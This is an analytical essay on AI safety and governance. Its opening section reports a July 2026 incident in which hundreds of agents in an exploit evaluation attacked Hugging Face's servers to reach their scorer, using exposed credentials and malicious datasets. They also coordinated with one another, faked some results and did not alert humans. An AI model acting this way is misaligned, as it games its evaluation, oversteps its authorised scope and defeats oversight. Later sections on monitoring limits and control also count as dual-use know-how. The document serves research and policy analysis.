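About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used malicious datasets to read files on the company's servers and then to run their own programs there.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

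| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of work | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

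Around 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand or gain access to the scorer. About 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records, though Wijk and colleagues found it hard to separate these two motives.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark that the agents had done what people asked. Some held back. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, which it called social engineering. But such concerns rarely changed what they did. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

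### Comparing the attack with older predictions

The account of reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) fits the attack closely. The paper warned that a capable agent might tamper with whatever computes its reward, and these agents spent days trying to do that. It also suggested using a sandbox to isolate an agent from its reward, and the attack shows how much that isolation depends on the sandbox.

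In his reply to Dewey in 2017, Soares listed several failures that MIRI expected. One was a system whose objective matches the intended one while the system is weak but diverges as the system becomes more capable. This reasonably describes agents that had learned to pass tests and became able to attack the scorer. He also expected systems to have incentives to mislead their programmers, but the evidence for this is weaker. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small faked results. In the cases the investigators saw, however, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. They very rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

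Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents with almost any goal would try to gain resources and survive. Two thirds of the 100 agents wanted infrastructure or credentials. But some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, to gain information that only other agents could use. A defender of the theory could say that these agents had little to lose, since most believed the scorer would reject them anyway, and one reasoned that its "own utility" might already be near zero. That may be correct, but if the theory is supported both when agents protect their survival and when they give it up, neither behavior is a good test of it.

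The 2016 paper also did not describe the cooperation between agents that made this attack so large. Amodei and colleagues illustrated all five problems with a single robot, while these agents built tools for one another, assigned work and persuaded others to sacrifice their chances. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which may explain their willingness to help. If so, someone who knew the training method would have been more likely to predict this cooperation than someone who knew only that the agents were capable.

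The attack surprised even specialists such as Cotra, who had spent years forecasting the effects of advanced AI and called it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In hindsight, it is easy to match an event like this with an earlier warning, because researchers have published many and readers remember the ones that came true. Some warnings, such as "AI will do things its developers don't want", could hardly have turned out false. The more specific prediction that reward hacking would become more common could have failed if developers had learned to write better rewards faster than agents learned to exploit them. But it gave no date or rate, so a developer could not have used it to work out how much protection an evaluation needed in July 2026.

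The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained and used that model. We therefore can't tell from the attack how much the behaviour depended on architecture.

The figures on motive are also uncertain. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. They had no time to check the classification of motives carefully, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. The attack was not an isolated case. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR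 has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

### Analysing a design before anyone builds it

A prediction is easier to check if it is tied to a specific design. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has done this for AI that would work like the human brain. In a series of posts from 2022, he divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns a model of the world during a person's life. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains drives largely fixed by genes, such as hunger, pain and social instincts. It rewards or punishes the thoughts and actions that the larger part produces.

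If developers copied this arrangement, they would have to write the drives themselves. Byrnes expects two kinds of failure. The drives might reward something other than what the developers wanted, or the learning part might form goals that match the drives during training but differ from them in new situations. He does not claim that AI will be built this way. His conclusions would not apply if the learning part of the brain turned out to depend heavily on built-in knowledge, or if developers reached general intelligence by another route.

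He used the same method on a design that LeCun proposed in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In this design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts the results of possible actions. A cost module scores those results, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost module consists of a fixed "intrinsic cost", which plays a role similar to pain and hunger, and a trainable "critic", which learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

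LeCun argues that systems of this kind would be controllable and safe. Developers would build in guardrail objectives, and the system could act only by finding a plan that satisfies them. For example, a household robot could have a fixed rule against moving its arms quickly while holding a knife near people. Users could not override such a rule with a clever prompt, as they can with chatbots. LeCun compares the remaining work to making aircraft safe, which engineers do by improving designs step by step. He also denies that intelligence by itself creates a drive to dominate.

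Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, identifies the intrinsic cost module as the source of the system's objectives. LeCun's paper suggests some contents for this module but does not specify how to write it. Byrnes argues that an AI built from those suggestions would probably have no concern for human welfare, and would have reasons to escape control and seek power. For example, developers would want to include curiosity because it helps a system learn, but a very capable system could satisfy its curiosity in ways that harm people. He considers it an open problem to write any intrinsic cost that would reliably make a system controllable while leaving it capable of difficult scientific work.

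A commenter asked how this differed from the whole alignment problem. Byrnes agreed that it didn't, and said LeCun's paper had made no progress on it.

The Atari experiments support part of his criticism. LeCun's actor would search for plans that a learned critic scores well, much as Christiano and colleagues' agents trained to satisfy a learned reward model. Those agents sometimes exploited the reward model's mistakes. A fixed guardrail avoids this problem, but it has to recognise danger in the system's learned internal representation. That may be practical for a knife and a moving arm, but it is much harder for a rule such as "do not deceive people". An incomplete rule would leave loopholes that the system could look for, as ExploitGym's agents did.

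LeCun's supporters can reply that the design is only a sketch and that developers could improve the cost module. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a response to Byrnes, proposes changes to the hierarchical version of the design that might solve the problems he found. It adds that the exercise is worthwhile even if nobody builds the system, because researchers will need practice at finding faults in safety proposals that AI systems write.

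Byrnes's analysis depends on particular design features, so anyone can check whether it applies to a real system. It would no longer apply if developers took the objectives from human examples instead of a fixed cost, or if the system stopped choosing actions by minimising a predicted cost. LeWAM, the 2026 JEPA that proposes its own actions, already meets the second condition in one mode, where it can carry out a proposed action without comparing alternatives. LeCun's argument for guardrails would not apply in that mode either, since the system does not check its plan against them before it acts.

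## How do laws and company rules limit systems whose design they do not specify?

Byrnes could analyse LeCun's proposal because LeCun had described its parts. Lawmakers and companies usually have to set limits without such a description, so they base their rules on the compute used for training, what a system can do in tests, or the developer's argument that the system is safe enough. A new architecture could undermine each of these in a different way.

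### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that this threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros at the time.

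California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The thresholds in both laws only determine which developers have the extra duties, and neither law forbids training above its threshold.

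Compute thresholds can apply before a system exists. According to a recital to the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, developers plan large training runs and allocate the compute in advance. A developer must therefore notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished.

Compute thresholds can miss dangerous systems because some architectures need less compute than others to reach the same ability. Suppose a transformer trained with 10^26 FLOP has a dangerous ability, and a new architecture can match it with a tenth of the compute. The new system would take 10^25 FLOP, which is far below California's threshold and exactly at the EU's. Both laws apply only above their thresholds, so even the EU's presumption would not cover this system unless its developer trained it slightly more. A tenfold gain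 is plausible, since the transformer's measured gain over the LSTM was already about 15 in small experiments. With a gain of 15, the new system would take 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below both thresholds.

California could lower its threshold to 10^25 operations, but the law would then also cover transformers trained with a tenth of the current threshold's compute, which are much less capable than those it covers now. No single threshold suits two architectures that differ in efficiency. If the new architecture's advantage grows with scale, the right correction also depends on the size of the training run.

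Compute thresholds become outdated even without a new architecture. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months.

The EU Act makes some allowance for this. The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, although EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25. Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest by showing that the model's capabilities do not present such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A system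 with a very efficient architecture could therefore fall below the threshold and still be regulated, but someone would first have to notice what it could do, and by then it would probably be in use.

California's definition of a frontier model has no alternative to compute. The legislature recognized this gap in *California SB 53* (2025), which states that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation. The gap extends to at least one company policy, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its scope from the Californian and EU definitions.

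Both laws also assume some things about design. The EU threshold applies to general-purpose models, and California's to models designed for general output and trained on broad data. A system trained only to break into computers might fall outside both definitions, however much compute was used to train it. Because both laws count training compute, they would underestimate a design that does more of its computation in use.

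### A limit on loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to train models below a certain log-perplexity (another name for loss) until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. A new architecture that reached that loss with a tenth of the compute might escape a limit on compute, but this limit would still apply to it.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of its models' loss on private code they had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began solving open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*,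 Pachocki acknowledged that the earlier abilities had not been obvious in advance either, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones.

He also listed several weaknesses of the measure, including that written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its loss. A loss limit would therefore have missed much of the acceleration that began in 2024. Companies use different training data and test sets, so their loss figures are not directly comparable.

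*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that loss per token depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters of code equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company's method divides the code into 250 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.80 per token. If the other's produces 320 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.625 per token and appears to have passed the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference.

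Such a correction would not help with a JEPA, because its loss measures a different quantity. A limit on loss therefore works much better when the architecture of a language model changes than when developers switch to a different kind of learning. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations and writes that shared standards must accommodate different technical approaches.

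### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold ties safeguards to what a system can do, however it works and however little compute it took. OpenAI published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under the framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
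- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a high-level goal.

These conditions would apply unchanged to a transformer, a JEPA or a program written by hand. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged to have met them. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September.

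The evidence came from running the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

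All of this required a finished or nearly finished model. Astra was already in use inside OpenAI on 7 August, when the company paused any work with it that did not meet stricter security requirements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that also call for tests during training, which can give an earlier warning. But a new architecture could change how fast a model learns, and therefore how much more capable it can become between two tests.

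A new architecture could also make the tests less reliable. Testers have years of experience in getting language models to perform well, yet they still sometimes badly underestimate the models' abilities, as the Naptime project showed with GPT-4 Turbo. They would know much less about how to draw out an unfamiliar system's abilities, so a result below the threshold would be weaker evidence that the system was safe.

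The safeguards might fail even if the tests worked. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests and uses automatic monitors to stop unauthorised actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes monitoring that OpenAI introduced that summer for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activations at every token, and automated investigators then examine its actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

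This requirement applies to every model "of Sol capability or higher", meaning at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever its architecture. But the monitoring depends on the architecture. Developers would have to retrain the activation classifiers for a new architecture, and investigators would have no written reasoning to examine if a model reasoned in internal vectors. A dangerous system could therefore meet the capability threshold even though the usual safeguards did not work on it.

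OpenAI's later proposal for shared standards partly addresses this. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can monitor their models. A model with hidden reasoning could fail this requirement even if no rule prohibited its design. The proposal still needs a way to measure how well developers can monitor systems very different from today's.

Anthropic's 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten, also required more than capability tests at one of its higher thresholds. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

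### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety Cases* suggests that the argument's conclusion should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, though it considers a mathematical guarantee probably infeasible. A regulator can require a safety case without knowing anything about the system's design, because the developer has to explain any aspects of the design that matter.

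In a 2024 paper, Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds. A developer might argue that a system can't cause a catastrophe, that external controls would prevent it from doing so, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses a similar division. These arguments require very different amounts of knowledge about the system's design.

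Tests alone can support the argument that a system is safe because it is unable to cause harm. If the system fails every relevant task by a wide enough margin, a reviewer doesn't have to know how it works. This argument stops working as systems improve, and it no longer holds for Astra when the risk is hacking.

Arguments that controls can limit a system's risks depend mainly on what the system can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that developers should now train frontier models without live access to the internet. OpenAI runs them in sandboxes and virtual machines and cuts off the whole cluster from outside. Developers can apply these restrictions to any program, but whether they hold depends on how good the system is at breaking out. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

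The hardest argument to support with tests is that a system would not misuse its abilities. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests in which safeguards were switched off or only observing, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but even a result of zero attempts bounds the risk only loosely. If a hypothetical system made no attempt in 300 independent tests, testers could be 95% confident that its rate was below about 1%, because a system with a 1% rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). A company that ran 10,000 agents in similar situations might still see up to about 100 attempts.

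Even that calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in real use. To support this assumption, a developer needs evidence about what the system learned in training and whether it can tell when someone is testing it. This evidence usually depends on the training method, and may depend on the architecture if it comes from tools that read a model's internal computations.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because the new complexity that emerges at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

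OpenAI's guidelines, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, vary in how much they assume about a system's design. Keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do and having strong models attack the sandbox would help with almost any system that acts on computers. The guideline against rewarding cheating applies only to systems that learn from rewards, and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders makes sense only if the model writes its reasoning down. The guidelines don't cover deployment, and because they were written for reinforcement learning, a developer who found a different way to train capable systems would need new ones.

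*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI researchers' approach to safety cases for departing from the methods that established industries use. Unlike a compute threshold, however, a safety case can at least state the premises that a new architecture might invalidate, so a reviewer can check them.

### How nuclear regulators approve a site before anyone chooses the reactor

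The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses early site permits to limit risk before a company chooses a reactor design. It created them in 1989 because, as Idaho National Laboratory explains, companies had been spending large amounts of time and money before they could settle basic questions about a site. The NRC's *Early Site Permit Applications for New Reactors* describes a review of the site's safety, the environmental effects and the emergency plans, independent of any specific reactor design. A permit lasts 10 to 20 years, and the NRC can renew it for another 10 to 20.

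Applicants who haven't chosen a reactor can use a plant parameter envelope, a list of limiting values for the future plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, published guidance on how to prepare one (NEI (2010) is its first version). As Terefenko, in *Applying The Plant Parameter Envelope to New Nuclear Facilities*, describes, applicants first identify candidate reactor technologies and then define values that bound them. The following numbers are hypothetical:

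| Parameter | Reactor A | Reactor B | Reactor C | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat (megawatts) | 2,000 | 1,200 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Height of tallest building (metres) | 60 | 75 | 30 | 75 |
| Radioactive release to air (units a year) | 8 | 5 | 11 | 11 |

No candidate has all three values in the last column, so the reviewers assess an imaginary plant that is worse than any of them. If the site is acceptable for that plant, it should be acceptable for any reactor that stays within every limit, including one not on the list. A reactor that exceeds a limit needs further review.

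Applicants have used envelopes for sites such as North Anna in Virginia and Grand Gulf in Mississippi. NRC staff have also used a "technology-neutral" envelope to assess the environmental effects of building and operating new reactors across the United States.

An early site permit does not authorise anyone to operate a reactor, and the NRC still has to review the actual design before it licenses the plant. The envelope therefore bounds the plant's effects on its surroundings but leaves much of the reactor's own safety to that later review. Even the site application has to include some information about the design, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

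The method works because engineers know which quantities matter and how they cause harm. They can use the amount of radioactive material a plant releases, the weather and the distance to the nearest homes to estimate the dose people would receive. The same physics applies to every reactor, and engineers can calculate most of a design's values before anyone builds it. The plant also stays on the site for which the NRC assessed it.

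A regulator could write a similar envelope for an AI data centre. It could limit computing power, internet connections and the number of systems running at once, whatever their architecture. Inspectors could measure all of these, but nobody knows how to calculate the harm that systems could cause within those limits. A short message leaving the data centre could contain a harmless sentence or a password to a hospital's network, and a limit on the amount of data would apply equally to both. Developers also can't calculate most of a new system's abilities before they train it, and someone who steals a model's weights can run them outside the data centre, where its limits do not apply.

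## When should safety researchers wait for a concrete system?

AI safety researchers can study a system before anyone has designed it, or wait until there is a concrete design to examine. Nuclear regulators, in a similar position, assess a site before anyone has chosen a reactor and assess the reactor once it has a design. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for many years that most AI safety work should wait.

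### The case for waiting

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson asked listeners to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He said it would have been silly for them to build a research field for these problems, because a field is useful only if people will need it soon after it is ready. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, so he saw AI safety as being in much the same position.

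Before engineers build a nuclear plant, they go through everything that could go wrong, including pairs of failures, and change the design to prevent the worst outcomes. Hanson pointed out that they do this with a particular plan in front of them, so they can see where a pipe could burst or a strut could break. People almost never manage this with only an abstract description of a system.

Robin Hanson returned to the argument in his 2022 essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, where he wrote that detailed knowledge of how systems do concrete tasks has usually been the key to controlling them. Waiting also increases the budget. Money that earns 3% a year above inflation doubles in about 23 years, so a donor who waits that long can pay for twice as much analysis, by people who know far more about the problem.

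Hanson worried that early warnings about AI would lead people to ignore later ones, when the danger had become real. He told AI Impacts that enthusiasts have been announcing for 50 years that the time has come to colonise space, and that the public has learned to ignore them.

He wanted some early work to continue, because somebody always has to ask whether it is time to start. He thought 100 people, or perhaps only ten, would be enough to think in general terms about what might go wrong. He also suggested a tracking system to alert everyone else when they should start.

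Yann LeCun has made a similar argument about engineering. In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI called for work on controlling AI much smarter than people. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, LeCun replied that this could wait until somebody had at least a rough idea of how to build a machine cleverer than a cat. In a passage reposted in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he compared the researcher to someone in 1925 urgently wanting to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He wrote that it would have been difficult to make such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented. In his 2026 conversation with James Manyika, published as LeCun and Manyika, he said that AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs before it reaches the kind of intelligence he is aiming for.

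The history of jets supports LeCun's point about design. The Comet was the first jet airliner, and two of them broke up in flight in 1954 because repeated pressurisation had weakened the metal of their cabins. Nobody in 1925 was likely to find that fault by thinking about large aircraft in general. But engineers found it by examining wreckage, and they could learn that way because the harm from a crash was limited to one aircraft.

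### The exception Hanson allows

Hanson accepts that early work is necessary if AI will become powerful suddenly. If a single system could overtake everything else before anyone could react, people could influence it only beforehand, and they would have to start early because they couldn't know when it would appear. He considers this possible but unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small steps. He cites records of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps made up a small part of total progress. Similarly, the most cited papers in every academic field receive a fairly small share of all citations. In 2022 he wrote that he was puzzled by AI risk experts who rejected the sudden scenario but still considered the work urgent.

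He also told AI Impacts that evidence about how much architecture matters could change his mind. As an AI researcher, he had noticed that papers presented their system's architecture as very important, but the good systems seemed to be good because people had worked hard to make everything function. He proposed measuring how much difference architecture makes. A 10% difference would hardly affect when powerful AI arrives, but if a better architecture can improve a system by a factor of 10 or 100, somebody could find one and suddenly be far ahead.

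Researchers have since estimated that the transformer reduces the compute needed, relative to the LSTM, by a factor of about 8 in small models and 60 or more at larger scale. Compute savings are only one way to measure an improvement, but these are much closer to Hanson's second case than to his first. Even so, nobody suddenly pulled far ahead. The inventors published the design, and its advantage grew over several years as everyone's compute budgets grew. A large gain from architecture can therefore arrive gradually, but the next one might be more abrupt if a company kept the design secret and already had the data centres to train it at full scale.

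### Why gradual progress may not be enough

In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019), Steven Byrnes agreed entirely that there will be far more safety work to do once people know what they are building. But he saw dozens of problems that researchers could already make progress on and that he did not expect to become much easier as AI advanced. Some are questions about a possible design, such as how to make AI safe if developers build it with reinforcement learning or brain-like algorithms. Others concern what people should want from any design. For example, if they want a system that limits its own impact or follows social norms, somebody has to define that precisely enough for a developer to build it.

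Byrnes also doubted that slow progress would leave enough time. If dangerous AI takes N years to develop and making it safe takes N + 5, people will be in trouble even if every step is small and visible. He imagined a decade or two of worsening accidents. After each one, people try many fixes, which either fail or make the AI less useful, so some developers carry on with the more powerful designs.

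His third point, the most relevant to architecture, is that some designs will cause worse safety problems than others, and current research affects which design people end up with. If a line of research looks dangerous while it is still decades from success, the world can fairly easily choose another. Once somebody has posted working code online, it is probably too late to switch, so waiting for a concrete system means giving up this choice.

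Latent reasoning is a current example. Before any leading model depended on it, researchers could warn that it would make models harder to monitor. They needed a fairly definite idea of the design, but not a finished system. Hanson's requirement for a concrete design and Byrnes's case for starting early are compatible here, because a design can be concrete enough to criticise long before anyone builds it.

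Byrnes was less impressed by the figures on citations. A field with an even spread of citations can still produce surprises like the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman announced in 2002 after mathematicians had failed to find one for about a century. In hindsight he had built on ideas from the 1980s, but beforehand nobody knew whether those ideas were on the right track or how many steps remained.

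Paul Christiano gave another answer to the problem of the unknown design in a 2016 essay on what he called prosaic AI. He thought developers might build human-level AI with methods much like the ones they already had, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In that case, researchers already knew enough about the design to begin safety work. The argument doesn't require this to be the most likely path. Powerful AI will probably come sooner if familiar methods are enough than if developers first have to invent new ones, so waiting would do the most harm in this case.

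Christiano's position has held up better than Hanson's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were large networks trained with reinforcement learning, and Christiano's 2017 work on human preferences applied to language models years later. In 2019 Hanson said it was already a fine time to work on concrete problems that people faced then, such as hacking and deepfakes. By that standard, he has no reason to object to research on today's agents. His argument now applies only to detailed work on the architectures that might replace them.

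### Which work is best done early

The philosopher Toby Ord set out a general theory of timing in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another risk was more important, that this part of the problem was not the difficult one, or that ordinary AI research would have solved it anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness, because people see a threat less clearly the further away it is. He found it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

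Four other effects favour an early start:

- **Changing course.** A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if somebody notices early.
- **Self-improvement.** Training or a better organisation pays off for longer if it comes sooner.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people early on could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some work consists of stages that have to follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do, so adding people at the end doesn't help much.

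Ord was least certain about serial depth, since the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. Serial depth matters a good deal for Byrnes's N + 5 years. A rich company can make up for a late start by hiring if safety research can be done in parallel, but not if the research consists of long experiments that each depend on the last.

Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on setting direction, building skills and recruiting, and leave more of the research on specific risks for later decades. At the time, expert surveys gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 or 2050. The decade he meant ended in 2024, so his schedule now favours specific research more than it did then.

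Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason for doing specific research early. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so each person's work will matter more than if it comes late. Only people working now can help in that case, so they should give early AI more weight than its probability alone suggests.

He turned this into a model. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so the value of one more year is inversely proportional to the total. This gives

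value(soon) / value(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work it will eventually receive. "Soon" meant within 20 years of 2015, and "later" meant the 50 years after that. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much total work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an extra year of work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as a year aimed at later AI.

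In a second model, work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today remains a 1% increase permanently. That removes most of the advantage of working on early AI. Using the median estimates, work aimed at late AI was then about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

The inputs were also very uncertain. In the first model, the lowest estimates give a ratio of 0.12 and the highest give 153. He concluded only that neither kind of work was worth vastly more than the other.

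The model doesn't cover architecture directly, but AI that arrives soon is more likely to resemble today's because it will have had less time to change. Cotton-Barratt noted that preparing for early AI may mean making assumptions about what kind of AI it will be, so that researchers have solved at least some cases. A group that studies today's transformers is working from that kind of assumption. Its findings may not apply to a system built in 2050, but many other researchers will have had time to study that system by then.

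### DeepMind's rule for deferring a risk

In DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues write that, for most risks, they prefer to release a technology in stages, observe what goes wrong and then add safeguards that address it, because premature rules can do more harm than good. They cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

Waiting to observe a harm before addressing it fails when the harm is too severe to let happen even once. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they could rule this out by calculation because they knew the relevant physics. Developers of a new AI system have no comparable theory, so they have to base precautions against severe harm on limited evidence, and some of those precautions will turn out to be unnecessary or impractical.

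Shah and colleagues therefore divide the severe risks in two. If they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, they propose research and safeguards now. If the capabilities are not yet on the horizon, they defer the risk until there is more evidence about them. The evidence may show that the worry was unfounded, and if it doesn't, safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a capability arises. They defer three main things:

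- **Goal drift**, in which a system's goals change as it reasons.
- **Systems that edit their own weights**, which they do not expect in the foreseeable future.
- **Superintelligence**, because it would probably have abilities that nobody can yet name, and these would need new safeguards.

Hanson would mostly wait until systems exist and visibly go wrong, while Shah and colleagues start earlier, when they can see a plausible way for the danger to arise.

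Deferring work on a risk makes sense only if someone keeps checking whether the reason for waiting still holds. For goal drift, Shah and colleagues said developers should keep monitoring how well AI learns new skills while in use. They mentioned ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles meant to be easy for humans and hard for AI, as a test of this ability. *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% on the original version, verified by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. On the third version, which puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments, the best score was 0.5% in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it had reached 62.7% by September on the foundation's standard set-up. A high score on puzzles doesn't show that a model's goals change while it works, and developers may have trained for this kind of task. But the ability on which the decision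 to wait depended has improved a great deal, so by DeepMind's own rule researchers should now reconsider goal drift.

The rule depends on the plan's assumption that capabilities will not jump suddenly. Shah and colleagues write that a single jump from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work would very likely bring a major problem they had not foreseen. The plan also requires safety research to keep pace if progress accelerates.

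Even if both conditions hold, researchers who follow the rule watch only for new capabilities, and a new architecture can disable a safeguard without adding any. For example, a company could replace written reasoning with latent reasoning in a model that still scores as expected on every test. Nothing in the model's capabilities would indicate that a deferred risk had become urgent, but the people monitoring it would have lost their main source of information. Researchers who use such a rule also need to revisit deferred risks whenever a feature that a safeguard relies on changes.

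### A worked example

The decision can be reduced to four numbers. The ones below are only an illustration, and none of them is a measurement.

A research group can study today's architecture now or wait for the next important system to appear. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that the architecture will change first, and that 30% of the group's work would transfer if it did. Work done now then keeps an expected share of its value equal to

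0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

Suppose also that the group would be twice as productive if it waited, because it could study the real system with better tools. Late work is worth 2 if enough time remains to do it, and nothing otherwise. If s is the chance that enough time remains, waiting is worth 2s on average, so it is better when 2s is above 0.72, which means s is above 36%.

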